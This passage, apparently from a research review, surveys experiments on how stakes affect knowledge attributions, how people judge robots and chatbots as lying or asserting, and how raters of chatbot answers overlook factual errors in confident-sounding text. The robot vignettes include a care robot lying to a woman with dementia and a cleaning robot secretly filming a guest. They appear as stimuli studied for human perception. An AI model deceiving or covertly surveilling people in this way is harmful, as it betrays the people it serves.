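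An important cheque may not be a high enough stake to affect people's judgments, so Francis and colleagues used four levels of stakes in six stories. In one, a researcher called Elaine follows a checklist to make a vaccine. At the lowest level, a mistake would give one volunteer mild cold symptoms. At the highest, it would kill 100 volunteers after days of severe pain. The 97 participants rated how far they agreed that Elaine knew, or did not know, that she was making the vaccine correctly. Their ratings hardly changed with the stakes in any story.

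Some experiments that vary the stakes while holding the evidence fixed have found an effect on knowledge judgments, but it has been hard to reproduce. Sripada and Stanley reported one in 2012, using stories about a woman with a nut allergy. When Francis and colleagues repeated the study, they found no effect in the two pairs of stories where the original had found one, and a small effect in the pair where it had found none. In that pair, participants also judged the woman's evidence to be weaker when the stakes were high. This fits the classical view that stakes can affect knowledge judgments by changing how good the evidence seems.

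### Questions about how much evidence someone needs

An evidence-seeking question asks how much evidence a character would have to gather before knowing something. Ángel Pinillos introduced this method in 2012 with a story about Peter, a student checking his English paper for typing errors. Participants said how many times Peter "has to" proofread the paper before he knows that it has none. Rose and colleagues report that the median answer was two when errors mattered little and five when they mattered a lot.

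Francis and colleagues asked a second group of 109 people evidence-seeking questions about the same six stories. This time, participants generally said that Elaine needed to consult her checklist more often as the possible harm increased, although in the stories with lives at stake the number of checks levelled off before the highest stakes. Since the stories had not changed, the type of question is the most likely reason for the different result.

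Porter, Barr and colleagues (2025), in *A puzzle about knowledge ascriptions*, found the same split across 17 populations in 11 countries, including Indigenous populations. They found evidence of a stakes effect with the evidence-seeking question but not with the evidence-fixed one. They conclude that people's beliefs about when it is appropriate to attribute knowledge differ from how they actually attribute it.

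Another explanation is that evidence-seeking questions measure how much someone ought to check. If Peter's grade depends on his paper having no errors, he should read it again even if he knows it has none. Buckwalter and Schaffer tested this idea by replacing "knows" in Pinillos's question with "believes", "guesses" and "hopes". The stakes effect persisted, even though people can hope a paper has no errors without proofreading it repeatedly. Buckwalter and Schaffer attributed the effect to the words "has to" in the question.

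This is a strong objection, but it does not prove that the whole effect is about checking. If the effect were larger with "knows" than with "hopes", the difference could still reflect a higher standard for knowledge. Francis and colleagues also argue that, in some of their experiments, more people answered that a character would "never" know, however often she checked, when the stakes were higher. In the six-story experiment, however, this increase was not statistically reliable. Fewer people did say that a character knew without checking at all when the stakes were higher, but they were still answering a question about how many times she "needs" to check.

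The same experiment shows how much the wording of an evidence-seeking question can matter. Participants answered "never" 2% of the time when asked how many times a character needs to check before she knows, but 22% of the time when asked how many times she can check and still not know. The two questions should have almost the same answer, because both concern the point at which she starts to know.

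Researchers could combine the two methods for a more direct test. They could tell some participants that Peter has proofread his paper twice, with either low or high stakes, and ask whether he knows that it has no errors. If people say that he knows after two readings but needs five, they probably mean that he should keep checking. If they say that he knows after two readings when the stakes are low but not when they are high, the higher stakes have raised the threshold for knowledge.

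### Questions about taking a claim back

Dinges and Zakkou introduced a retraction question in *Much at Stake in Knowledge* (2021), in which participants say whether they stand by an earlier claim to know something. Participants imagine telling a colleague, "I know the bank will be open tomorrow," because they remember visiting it on a Saturday three weeks before. They then imagine a phone call from their partner. In the neutral version, the partner talks about a sick child and dinner. In the high-stakes version, the partner says it would be a disaster if the money were not in the account by Saturday. In a third version, the partner reports seeing a sign that another branch no longer opens on Saturdays.

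In the original experiment, 9.8% withdrew the claim after the neutral call, 48% after learning of the higher stakes and 96.1% after hearing the evidence against it. Shurakov repeated the experiment in *The Stakes Effect* (2025) and found almost the same pattern, with 7%, 53% and 95% withdrawing it. He also tested a third-person version, in which the participant says that a colleague, Peter, knows the bank will be open, and 11%, 61% and 94% withdrew that claim. He analysed answers from 100 people for each version, after excluding those who failed a question about the details of the story.

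Participants in that experiment had only imagined making the claim, and some may never have agreed with it. In a second experiment, Shurakov first asked them to choose between "I know the bank will be open tomorrow" and "I don't know". He excluded the roughly 12% who chose "I don't know". Of the rest, 6% withdrew the claim after the neutral call and 43% when the stakes rose. Most of the effect therefore cannot come from people who doubted the claim from the start.

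The table gives the size of the effect under each method. The retraction rows show the share who stood by the claim.

| Question | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Is Bob's statement "I know" true? (Rose and colleagues) | 85% yes | 82% yes |
| Does Bob know, or only think he knows? (Rose and colleagues) | 63% knows | 58% knows |
| How many times does Peter have to proofread before he knows? (Pinillos) | Median 2 | Median 5 |
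| Do you stand by "I know"? (Shurakov, first experiment) | 93% yes | 47% yes |
| Do you stand by "I know", having chosen to say it? (Shurakov, second experiment) | 94% yes | 57% yes |

Shurakov argues that the results seriously challenge classical invariantism. They also pose a problem for the view that only the subject's own stakes matter, because people withdrew their claim about Peter even though he had nothing at stake in the cheque. But someone answering a retraction question may decline to stand by a claim she still thinks was true, because she no longer wants to be responsible for it. Shurakov acknowledges that declining to stand by a claim differs from taking it back, and his participants never said whether the original claim had been true.

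In the high-stakes call, participants also imagine finding the bank closed, while the neutral call does not mention the bank. Some participants may have withdrawn the claim because the call made a closed bank vivid. Dinges and Zakkou examined this explanation and found that thinking of more ways to be wrong accounted for only part of the effect.

Another difference between the methods may be just as important. Rose and colleagues told their participants that the bank would be open on Saturday, so nobody had to worry that Bob was mistaken. Participants in the retraction experiments had no such assurance. We therefore cannot attribute the contrast between 82% and 47% to the retraction question alone. A fairer comparison would give both groups the same information about the bank.

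### Judgments about how to act

Stakes may seem to matter because they change what a person should do. In *Descartes's Schism, Locke's Reunion*, Turri and Buckwalter measured judgments about action and knowledge separately. They gave each of 602 people one of 40 versions of a story about an intelligence analyst who receives information about a foreign operative called Ivan. The information concerned either which hand he uses or whether he had bought a nuclear weapon. In some versions, the analyst was "you". Participants then rated whether the information was true and whether the analyst believed it, had good evidence for it, should write it in Ivan's file, and knew it.

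Higher stakes lowered knowledge ratings slightly, and lower ratings of truth and evidence accounted for the change. Knowledge ratings were much more closely related to ratings of what the analyst should do than to stakes. When the researchers used all the ratings together to predict knowledge, the standardized coefficients, which put the ratings on a common scale, were .42 for action, .35 for truth, .07 for evidence and −.07 for belief. In a second experiment, about a barista updating a menu, the coefficients were .25 for action, .32 for truth, .26 for evidence and .05 for belief.

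The two studies measured different things, so the negligible role of belief need not contradict the results about Steve. Turri and Buckwalter asked whether a character thinks something is so, and most participants agreed that the character does. Fischer and colleagues described Steve as confident or uncertain. Together, the results suggest that people give little weight to whether someone merely believes something but a great deal to how sure the person is.

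A correlation between action and knowledge judgments does not show which causes the other. Someone might decide that the analyst knows the information and conclude that she should write it down, or first decide that she should write it down and then say that she knows it. Turri, Buckwalter and Rose tried to settle the question in *Actionability Judgments Cause Knowledge Judgments* with two further experiments and a causal search.

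In their first experiment, 200 people read about an analyst who receives information about a man named Ivan. In the low-stakes version, she hears that he has given up a diet and no longer jogs. In the high-stakes version, she hears that he has stopped selling arms to terrorists and is no longer a threat, and her report is final and she will be accountable for decisions based on it. On a scale from 1 to 7, agreement that she should write the information in the report fell from 5.20 with low stakes to 3.60 with high stakes, and agreement that she knew it fell from 4.53 to 3.49.

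The search algorithm starts with a diagram in which none of the measured judgments affects any other. It adds the arrows that most improve the fit to the data, after accounting for the number of arrows, and then removes any that do not help. In the best-fitting diagram, judgments about action caused judgments about knowledge. A diagram with that arrow reversed fit the data poorly.

The second experiment, with 205 people, was about a woman who updates the menu for a chain of coffee shops. In the low-stakes version, participants rated whether she should write that the coffee came from northern Colombia, which mattered to customers interested in the history of coffee. In the high-stakes version, they rated whether she should write that it contained pine nuts, which mattered to customers with severe nut allergies. Here people were more willing to say she should act when the stakes were higher,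 probably because customers with allergies needed the warning. In the best-fitting model, judgments about action again influenced judgments about knowledge, but knowledge ratings were almost the same at low and high stakes (6.13 and 6.19).

These models depend on assumptions that the experiments do not test. Turri and colleagues varied the stakes but did not vary judgments about action independently, so their conclusion about which judgment influences the other depends on the statistical model. They acknowledge that something they did not measure might cause both judgments. This is a particular concern in the second experiment, where they did not ask participants about truth or evidence. A participant who thought the woman had good evidence might, for that reason alone, have said both that she knew and that she should put the information on the menu.

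The data from the menu experiment also fit an alternative model, in which knowledge judgments and stakes each affect judgments about action. This model predicts no relation between stakes and knowledge judgments, and the experiment found almost none. Its chi-squared statistic, calculated from the published comparison of knowledge ratings, is about 0.15. The model that Turri and colleagues favour has the same number of causal arrows and a value of 2.68, and lower values mean a closer fit. They report rejecting a model in which stakes affect knowledge judgments, which then affect judgments about action, but they do not report testing the alternative model.

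Turri and Buckwalter ran the same kind of search on the earlier data and could not settle the direction there either, although a model that put knowledge first fitted better. The experiments are good evidence that people connect knowing something with being entitled to act on it, but much weaker evidence that they decide about action first. Most of the actions also involved writing something down, which is a way of asserting it, so the connection may be different for actions such as taking a medicine.

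### Good and bad side effects

Moral judgments can also affect how readily people say that someone knows something. In *The Epistemic Side-Effect Effect*, Beebe and Buckwalter (2010) used a story in which a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will increase profits and harm the environment. The chairman replies that he does not care about the environment and approves the programme, which causes the harm. In another version, the programme helps the environment instead. Participants agreed more strongly that the chairman knew about the effect when it was harmful than when it was beneficial.

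People were readier to say that the chairman knew about the harm than about the benefit, although in both versions he hears the same kind of report from the same person and it turns out to be true. A demand for stronger evidence when more is at stake would not explain this difference. The harm may have given the chairman a reason to act differently, which draws attention to what he knew, or people may say "he knew" partly to blame him. The experiment does not separate these explanations, and neither requires participants to believe that he had better evidence of harm than of benefit.

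### Three ways to ask about Palau

The three question forms could lead to quite different conclusions about what people think a chatbot knows. Suppose a chatbot says the capital of Palau is Ngerulmud, and the user needs the name for either a pub quiz or a legal document. The predictions in the table are inferences from the experiments about Bob, Elaine and Peter.

| Form | Possible question | Likely effect of moving from the quiz to the document |
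|---|---|---|
| Evidence-fixed | "The chatbot found the name on one government website. Does it know the capital?" | Little or none |
| Evidence-seeking | "How many sources does the chatbot need to check before it knows the capital?" | A higher number |
| Retraction | "You told a colleague that the chatbot knows the capital. Do you stand by that?" | More people withdraw the claim |

The third-person retraction experiment is the closest parallel to judging a chatbot, because a chatbot, like Peter, loses nothing if the answer is wrong, and any loss falls on the user. If people treat chatbots as they treated Peter, a user with a lot to lose may decline to say that the chatbot knows the answer, even though nothing about the chatbot has changed.

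The parallel might fail because the stories stated what evidence the characters had, whereas a rater who reads "It's Ngerulmud" usually sees none. The rater might then imagine better or worse evidence depending on the stakes, which would produce a stakes effect even on an ordinary question about knowledge. The results about Steve may not carry over to capital cities either. Fischer and colleagues say that researchers still need to test uncontested facts, such as the capital of Germany. A rater who has looked up Palau may be much less willing to attribute knowledge to a model that confidently answers "It's Koror" than their participants were to attribute it to Steve.

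A researcher could test these predictions by showing raters the chatbot's sources and randomly varying only what the user needs the answer for. Raters would say separately whether the answer is true, whether the chatbot knows it, and whether the user should check it before relying on it. If higher stakes changed only the last judgment, a developer would have reason to add a link to the source, but not to conclude that people thought the chatbot knew less.

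## How people judge whether a machine lies, believes or should speak

Bob, Steve and the other characters in experiments on knowledge can clearly have beliefs and tell lies, but whether a chatbot can do either is less clear. A rater who sees a chatbot give a false answer might call it a lie, or might think that machines cannot lie. Some researchers have tested how people apply words like "lie" and "believe" to machines, mostly using stories about robots.

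### A robot receptionist

Philosophers often describe a typical lie as a false statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes to deceive. Kneer (2021), in *Can a Robot Lie?*, recounts a 1981 experiment in which Coleman and Kay varied these three features separately. The speaker's belief affected people's judgments most, and whether the statement was false affected them least. When a speaker tried to deceive someone with a true statement that she believed was false, 70% of participants still said she was lying.

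Kneer tested whether people judge robots in the same way. He preregistered the experiment, recruited 399 people in the United States and analysed the answers of the 333 who passed his checks. Each person read one version of a story about Ken, a hotel receptionist who is either an experienced employee or "an advanced robot driven by artificial intelligence". A guest asks to speak to the manager. Ken thinks the manager is in her office and does not want to be disturbed, but he tells the guest that the manager is not in the hotel. In some versions the manager is in her office, and in others she has just gone out without Ken noticing, so what he says is accidentally true.

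| Judgment | Ken's reply is false | Ken's reply is accidentally true |
|---|---|---|
| Ken lied | Human 92%, robot 92% | Human 75%, robot 64% |
| Ken intended to deceive | No reliable difference between human and robot | More people said so of the human |
| Ken actually deceived the guest | Nearly everyone agreed | Under 20% agreed |
| Ken deserves blame | Human and robot about equal | Human and robot about equal, but lower |

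Kneer concludes that the everyday concept of lying applies to robots just as it does to people, at least in this setting. The results for the false reply support him. With the true reply, the gap between 75% and 64% was not statistically significant, but only 143 people read those versions. If the two groups were about equal in size, the 95% confidence interval for the gap is roughly −4 to 26 points, so the experiment does not rule out a substantial difference.

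The experiment also tests discriminant validity, though Kneer did not design it for that purpose. Ken thinks and says the same things whether the manager is in or out. Even so, the share of people who said that the speaker lied was lower when the reply happened to be true, by 28 percentage points for the robot and 17 for the human. The truth of the reply therefore influenced judgments of lying even when people knew what the speaker thought.

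Kneer told his participants what Ken "thinks" and "knows", so they never had to decide whether a robot can believe something or work out what this one believed. Raters of a real chatbot are not given this information. Kneer's participants may also have accepted the robot's thoughts as part of the story without believing that actual machines have thoughts.

People's willingness to describe machines in mental terms also depends on the situation. Kneer reports that when he and Stuart gave people stories that raised moral questions, participants were about as willing to attribute knowledge to an AI system as to a human. Even when they could choose "knowledge" in quotation marks instead, most chose the word without them. In a study of art, however, Mikalonytė and Kneer found that people would not say an AI painter believed it was making a painting, even when they accepted the result as art.

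### Deception that people approve of

In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024) analysed answers from 498 people who each read one of three stories. In the first, a woman with Alzheimer's disease has forgotten that her husband is dead. When she asks about him, her care robot says he will be home soon. In the second, a cleaning robot in a holiday home secretly films a guest. In the third, a robot that has no feelings complains of soreness while helping a shop worker carry a couch, and she tells it to stop.

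| What the robot did | Said it was deceptive | Mean deceptiveness (0 to 100) | Mean approval (−100 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told Maria that her husband would be home soon | 55% | 62.4 | 22.7 |
| Secretly filmed a guest | 73% | 78.3 | −74.6 |
| Complained of soreness | 55% | 60.4 | −39.3 |

People found the robots in the first and third stories about equally deceptive, but average approval of the two differed by 62 points. When Rosero and colleagues asked people how they would justify the care robot's behaviour, many said it had prevented harm or spared Maria's feelings. Asking people to choose between these two robots would show which behaviour they liked better, but not how deceptive they found each robot.

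The experiment used only one story for each kind of deception, so it cannot show that people generally approve of one kind more than another. Maria's illness or the trouble the robot caused Anita may explain the difference. Some participants may also have judged something other than the behaviour the researchers intended. When asked what behaviour they had been thinking about, between 60% and 72% explicitly named the intended one.

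The low figure for Maria's robot is surprising, because the robot knows that her husband has been dead for about three years and its answer is a plain lie by the usual criteria. 22% of participants said that its behaviour was not deceptive, and another 22% were unsure. By comparison, 92% of Kneer's participants said that the robot Ken lied when his reply was false. Perhaps people were reluctant to use a critical word for a kind act, especially just after rating their approval of it. Some may have thought that a robot cannot deceive anyone, since 14 people mentioned its programming or an inability to deceive when they justified its behaviour. If approval did affect the answers, a rater might likewise call a chatbot's answer honest because it seems appropriate.

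Raters may also disagree about who is being dishonest. Of the 161 people who read about the filming, 111 said the owner or manager of the house had also been deceptive, and 16 named the robot's programmer or creator. In the other two stories, more than three-quarters of readers named nobody besides the robot. A rater who thinks a company has made its chatbot misleading could therefore blame the company and still rate the chatbot as honest.

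### What entitles a speaker to say something

A norm of assertion is a standard a speaker must meet to be entitled to state something as fact. Philosophers have proposed several, and applying them to the two confident answers about the capital of Palau gives different results. The table is based on the assumption that the models have beliefs.

| Say something only if... | "It's Koror" (almost certain) | "It's Ngerulmud" (40% sure) |
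|---|---|---|
| it is true | Breaks the norm | Meets it |
| you believe it | Meets it | Breaks it |
| you have good reason to believe it | Depends on the model's evidence | Probably breaks it |
| you know it | Breaks it | Breaks it |

The belief norm is closest to the definition of honesty. A rater who applied the knowledge norm would reject both a false answer and a guess.

In *Vision, Knowledge, and Assertion*, Turri defends the knowledge norm partly with evidence from ordinary conversation. People ask for information by saying "Do you know what time it is?" and decline to give it by saying "Sorry, I don't know." They challenge a claim by asking whether the speaker really knows it. These habits would make sense if people expected speakers to state only what they know.

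Turri also describes two earlier experiments on human characters. In one, participants were more likely to say that a character should state something when told that she knew it than when told that she was certain of it or correctly believed it. In the other, participants strongly agreed that a character should make a statement when told that she knew it was true, and strongly disagreed when told that she did not. The second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because "she does not know" may also suggest that she has no evidence or has doubts.

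Another possibility is that knowledge and the right to speak have a common cause. If someone sees a monkey in a tree, seeing it might give her knowledge and also entitle her to tell others, even if the knowledge itself doesn't entitle her. Turri tested this with a story about Agnes, who is mapping the monkeys in a forest and sees a vervet monkey. Vervets usually have grey hair, but a few are white. The vervet is grey in one version of the story, and in the other it is white and sits among white snow monkeys that look just like it. Participants rated three statements from 1 to 7, and Turri analysed the answers of 194 people who passed a comprehension check.

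| Statement | Grey vervet | White vervet |
|---|---|---|
| Agnes knows that there is a vervet in the tree | 6.03 | 4.93 |
| Agnes sees that there is a vervet in the tree | 6.26 | 5.47 |
| Agnes should tell the team that there is a vervet in the tree | 5.96 | 5.36 |

The results help Turri answer an objection from philosophers who reject the knowledge norm. These philosophers imagine someone who looks at a real house in a place full of film-set houses. They think she does not know there is a house, because she could easily have been looking at a fake, but is still entitled to say there is one. The case of the white vervet among its lookalikes is similar, but participants did not accept the statement while denying the knowledge. All three ratings fell but stayed above the midpoint of 4.

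Turri then searched for the causal model that best fitted the ratings. In that model, judgments about what Agnes knows affect judgments about what she sees, which affect judgments about what she should say. A common-cause model, in which judgments about seeing separately affect the other two, fitted less well (chi-squared of 9.27 against 2.79). Turri takes this as new evidence for the knowledge norm, but neither model directly links knowing to what Agnes should say. When he put knowing in the middle of the chain, which added that link, the fit was very poor (49.28). The participants' views about what Agnes should say were thus more closely tied to what she sees than to what she knows. Turri could answer that seeing that something is so is a way of knowing it, but then the experiment does little to distinguish his view from its rival.

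All these speakers are human. If people hold chatbots to the same standard, then when asked about a chatbot's honesty, they may consider whether it was in a position to say what it said.

### Whether chatbots assert anything

A norm of assertion applies to chatbots only if they make assertions, which many philosophers doubt. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, give three reasons to take the idea seriously:

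- Developers train chatbots to be informative, and people use them because their answers are true often enough. Many philosophers think that assertion aims at truth.
- Chatbots also ask questions, give warnings and write fiction. People complain about a false answer to a factual question but not about a false sentence in a story, so they already treat some outputs as claims of fact.
- Chatbots can often defend a claim, explain it, avoid contradicting it and withdraw it when someone shows that it is wrong, as people expect a speaker to do.

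Critics argue that a speaker must understand what it says to assert it, and that a system trained only on text may not. Others argue that assertion requires beliefs and intentions, so ants that happened to trace "N'djamena is the capital of Chad" in the sand would not have asserted anything. The philosopher Paul Grice's account requires even more. The speaker must intend the listener to form a belief, to recognize this intention, and to form the belief partly because of that recognition.

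Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI Assertion*, set two requirements. First, the system's outputs must have the function of describing how things are. They think that a model trained only to continue text fails this test, but that one with further training in correctness may pass. Second, the people who deal with the system must be able to sanction it, which means penalizing it for breaking the norms of assertion. According to Williams and Bayne, this involves three conditions:

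1. People keep track of how credible the system is.
2. The system is sensitive to the fact that they do.
3. Losing credibility is bad for the system.

Butlin and Viebahn accept that chatbots meet the first condition. They think some may meet the second, because RLHF changes a model in response to people's judgments of its credibility. But they think chatbots fail the third. They compare a chatbot to a thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings. After enough complaints the thermometer recalibrates itself, but nobody would say that people had punished it or that its readings were assertions. A loss of credibility would probably be bad for a system only if the system were conscious or cared about something, and they see little reason to think that either is true of current chatbots.

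On this view, a low rating changes a model without penalizing it. But the view has the awkward implication that two systems could defend and withdraw the same claims in the same conversations, and only one would be making assertions, because only one had something to lose. Cappelen and Dever have suggested that existing theories of assertion depend too much on accidental features of human speech. Williams and Bayne reply that Cappelen and Dever have not supplied a better one.

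Some philosophers look for a middle position. Nickel compares a machine to a girl whose father sends her to buy flour. She speaks, but the request is her father's. The comparison works less well for a chatbot, because its answers are often hard to attribute to any person. Williams and Bayne instead propose that chatbots make "proto-assertions", an in-between category based on how the ability to assert develops.

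Ratings of honesty depend on whether a chatbot can make statements, but ratings of truth do not. "It's Ngerulmud" is correct whether or not anyone has asserted it, whereas under the definition of Evans and colleagues, a system that never states anything is trivially honest. Raters are unlikely to reason this way, given how readily Kneer's participants called a robot's reply a lie. Still, how people use the word "lie" does not settle whether a chatbot can make a statement.

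### What it would take for a model to know something

Experts also disagree about knowledge in machines. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) surveyed about 100 people, roughly half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. Respondents rated their agreement with five definitions of knowledge.

| Knowledge is... | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
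| true belief | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| true belief with a justification | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| a basic state that other concepts cannot explain | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| belief that comes from intellectual virtue, such as aiming at the truth | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| belief that helps to make correct predictions | 60% disagreed | 31% agreed, 36% disagreed |

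Only 11% of the philosophers said language models know things now, while 54% said they do not. The computer scientists were almost evenly split, with 34% saying yes and 31% saying no. More people in both groups thought the models could know things in theory (24% of philosophers and 55% of computer scientists). The groups were small, so 34% of the computer scientists is about 13 people.

Whether a model counts as knowing a claim can depend on the definition of knowledge. Under Fierro and colleagues' version of the true-belief definition, a model knows a claim *p* only if it believes *p*, believes everything that follows from *p*, and believes nothing that implies *p* is false. They tested Llama 3, a language model from Meta, on the claim that platypuses are mammals. The model agreed, but it also answered that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not, which together imply that platypuses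 are not mammals. It therefore did not know the claim under this definition. It did know the claim under the justification definition, because it could correctly explain why platypuses count as mammals despite their unusual features.

The consistency test is stricter than the standard most people apply to each other. Someone who says that mammals do not lay eggs usually means that most don't, and nobody would conclude that she doesn't know about platypuses. A rater asked whether a chatbot knows something also has to choose a standard, probably without noticing.

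### Knowing things and holding beliefs

People's views of what language models can do also depend on how others describe the models. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 470 people to watch either no video or a video of under five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, the extent to which language models have each of 40 mental capacities.

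People who watched the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. They rated cognitive capacities such as reasoning higher (5.00 against 4.47), as well as those that Chen and colleagues call emotional (2.15 against 1.62), but not bodily ones. The effect remained when the researchers left out five capacities that the video had mentioned. The machine and tool videos did not change these ratings. Describing the model in a rater's instructions might have a similar effect, although the researchers did not test ratings of individual answers for honesty or knowledge.

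A repeat of the experiment nine months later, with 604 new people and ten of the capacities, found that the companion video had the same effect. The five cognitive capacities, which included "knowing things", had an average rating of 5.22. The emotional group, which included "holding beliefs" along with free will, thoughts, intentions and self-awareness, averaged 2.19. These averages don't give the rating for any single capacity, but they suggest that many people think a language model knows things and doubt that it believes them. Someone with this view would have trouble applying a definition of honesty that compares what a model says with what it believes.

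The low ratings for the group that includes intentions seem to conflict with Kneer's experiment, in which about three-quarters or more of participants in every version said that Ken intended to deceive. The different methods probably explain much of this. Kneer described a particular robot that makes its own decisions and has a reason to mislead a guest, while Chen and colleagues asked about language models in general. Kneer also cites a study by Banks in which people interpreted robots' behaviour much as they would a human's but declined to say outright that robots have minds.

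Participants in the second experiment also answered eight factual questions with help from a fictitious language model called Theta. They gave the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time, and this share hardly differed between the videos. People who think a model has a richer mental life therefore do not necessarily rely on it more.

Researchers seem to have done little direct work on whether people think a real chatbot knows, believes or lies in a particular answer. A short search for experiments from 2025 and 2026 found few. *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, a study of ChatGPT based on a survey of 220 people and 12 interviews, counts false, inaccurate or misleading information as deceptive behaviour. Of these kinds of information, people most often encountered the oversimplified and the outdated. By that standard, the outdated answer "It's Koror" is deceptive even if the model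 sincerely believes it.

If people were asked directly whether a chatbot knows something or lied, their answers would still need interpretation. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) argues that people can use the same words about a chatbot's consciousness to express anything from pretence to real belief. The same may be true when someone says that a chatbot "knows" the capital of Palau or "lied" about it.

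### What raters answer when asked about honesty

Raters who see only a chatbot's answer cannot tell whether it matches what the model believes, and many may doubt that the model believes anything. They are more likely to judge instead whether a person would have been entitled to give that answer. That depends on whether the answer is true, whether the speaker seems to know it, and whether it was right to give it. This is an inference, because the experiments on entitlement were about human speakers and those on deception used stories about robots.

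This would produce the wrong honesty scores for the two confident answers about Palau. A rater who has looked up the capital would probably mark "It's Ngerulmud" as honest, although the model had put its chance of being right below half, and "It's Koror" as dishonest, although the model was sincere. Telling raters how sure each model was might correct much of this error, since most of Kneer's participants said the robot had lied even when its reply turned out to be true. But about a third disagreed, so some raters would probably still rate the lucky guess highly for honesty.

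## Whether raters can separate factual errors from overall quality

If raters can't judge factual errors separately from their overall opinion of an answer, they are unlikely to do better with honesty, because they can look up facts but not a chatbot's beliefs. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) ran two experiments with language models of that time to test whether raters can judge factual errors separately.

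### Which errors lower an overall score

Hosking and colleagues gave four language models three kinds of task: summarizing news articles, writing product descriptions and answering how-to questions. They added texts written by people, which made 900 answers in all. One group of online workers scored each answer's quality from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A different group marked whether it contained any of ten kinds of error:

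- a factual error
- a misrepresentation of something in the prompt, which the researchers call inconsistency
- a contradiction of itself
- irrelevant material
- the wrong format or length
- repetition
- refusal of a reasonable request
- harmful content
- mistakes in grammar or spelling
- a claim or offer beyond a chatbot's limits, such as offering to make a phone call

The instructions told the second group to look facts up and to judge each kind of error separately.

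The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the quality score given by the other group:

predicted score = b − w₁x₁ − w₂x₂ − … − w₁₀x₁₀

Each x is 1 if the answer contains that error and 0 if not, and each w is the number of points the error subtracts. They used lasso regression, which penalizes large weights, so an error that adds little to the prediction gets a weight of zero. Six of the ten errors had nonzero weights. Refusal had the largest, while factual errors and inconsistency had much smaller ones.

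The penalty doesn't seem to explain this result, because it lowers the weights of rarer errors more, and factual errors were more common than refusals (about 6% of answers against 2%). In the usual form of the method, with the setting of 0.01 that Hosking and colleagues chose, the penalty lowers a weight by about 0.01 / (p(1 − p)), where p is the share of answers with the error. An error found in 1% of answers would get no weight unless it lowered the rating by about a full point. That may be why the four errors with no weight were also the rarest.

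A better objection is that the workers may have marked factual errors inaccurately. They agreed much less about factual errors than about refusals, with scores of 0.64 and 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. If they missed many false answers, those answers were counted as error-free, which would make factual errors seem to lower quality scores less than they did. But the people scoring quality weren't told to look anything up, so they probably missed at least as many. The low weight on factual errors may therefore be partly due to people not noticing them, rather than only to people not minding them.

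The workers who marked errors also gave an overall score at the end. In almost every case, this score was more closely related to the errors than the other group's score. Hosking and colleagues attribute the difference to priming, meaning that the list of errors changed what people looked for. But these workers gave both ratings, so their general opinion of an answer could have influenced both. A third group that read the list and then gave only an overall score would help separate the two explanations.

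### Answers to a different prompt

The first experiment also included answers that the same model had produced for a different prompt. If someone asks how to clean a kettle and gets an accurate recipe for sloe gin, a careful rater should mark the recipe as irrelevant but not false.

Workers rated the mismatched answer lower than the other one more than 97% of the time, so they were paying attention. They correctly marked mismatched answers as less relevant and less consistent with the prompt, and they did not mark them more often for refusals, repetition or formatting errors. But they also marked them more often as factually wrong and self-contradictory. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people decide early that an answer is bad and then assume it contains more errors, which would be a halo effect.

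Some true statements become false when paired with a different prompt. "It holds two litres" may be true of a kettle but not of the jacket described in the prompt. Workers were instructed to judge facts regardless of the request, but they still had to decide what "it" referred to. This could explain some of the extra factual errors, especially in product descriptions. It explains the extra self-contradictions less well, because the prompt does not affect whether an answer contradicts itself. At least part of the result therefore looks like a halo effect.

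### Answers that sound sure

In the second experiment, Hosking and colleagues replaced the human-written texts with answers from Llama 2 13B Chat, a Meta model trained with RLHF. They added hidden instructions to some prompts for the model to sound cautious and uncertain, sound authoritative, use simple words, or use technical language. Separate groups rated the 1,500 answers for overall quality, for errors, and for assertiveness and complexity.

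A hidden instruction could also change how many errors an answer contained. The three authors marked a sample of 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table leaves out refusals.

| Hidden instruction | Factual errors found by workers | Factual errors found by authors | Inconsistencies found by workers | Inconsistencies found by authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
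| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Use simple words | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 16.7% |
| Use technical language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 10.2% |

Workers reported about three times as many factual errors in cautious answers as in authoritative ones, but the authors found half as many in the cautious answers as in the authoritative ones. The error rates found by the two groups differed by 5 percentage points for cautious answers and 22 for authoritative ones. An answer's complexity had little effect on how many factual errors the workers reported.

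The authors' labels are an imperfect standard because the authors knew what they were testing and could often have guessed the hidden instruction from an answer's tone. Their percentages also imply small samples, such as 6 errors in 48 cautious answers and 14 in 57 authoritative ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Yet if the true error rates were equal, the workers should have reported errors at about the same rate in both sets. The evidence that assertive wording influenced the workers is therefore stronger than the estimates of how many errors they missed.

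Removing refusals also makes the comparison harder to interpret. Asking models to sound cautious raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, so the remaining cautious answers may have been to easier prompts. Hosking and colleagues also noticed that these answers tended to be shorter and so contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

The effort of looking up facts can't fully explain why workers missed errors. Anyone can see repetition by reading the answer, yet in authoritative answers the workers reported it 1.2% of the time, while the authors reported it 10.5% of the time.

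Quality ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness ratings and 0.53 with complexity ratings. Different people gave the ratings, so one person's general impression cannot explain these correlations. But the form asked how "assertive and persuasive" an answer was, and a good answer may be persuasive because it is good. People may also dislike hedges for reasons unrelated to factual errors.

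All the models date from 2023 or earlier. Newer models may make fewer errors, and those errors may be harder to notice, so these error rates should not be applied to them.

### How to test for a halo effect

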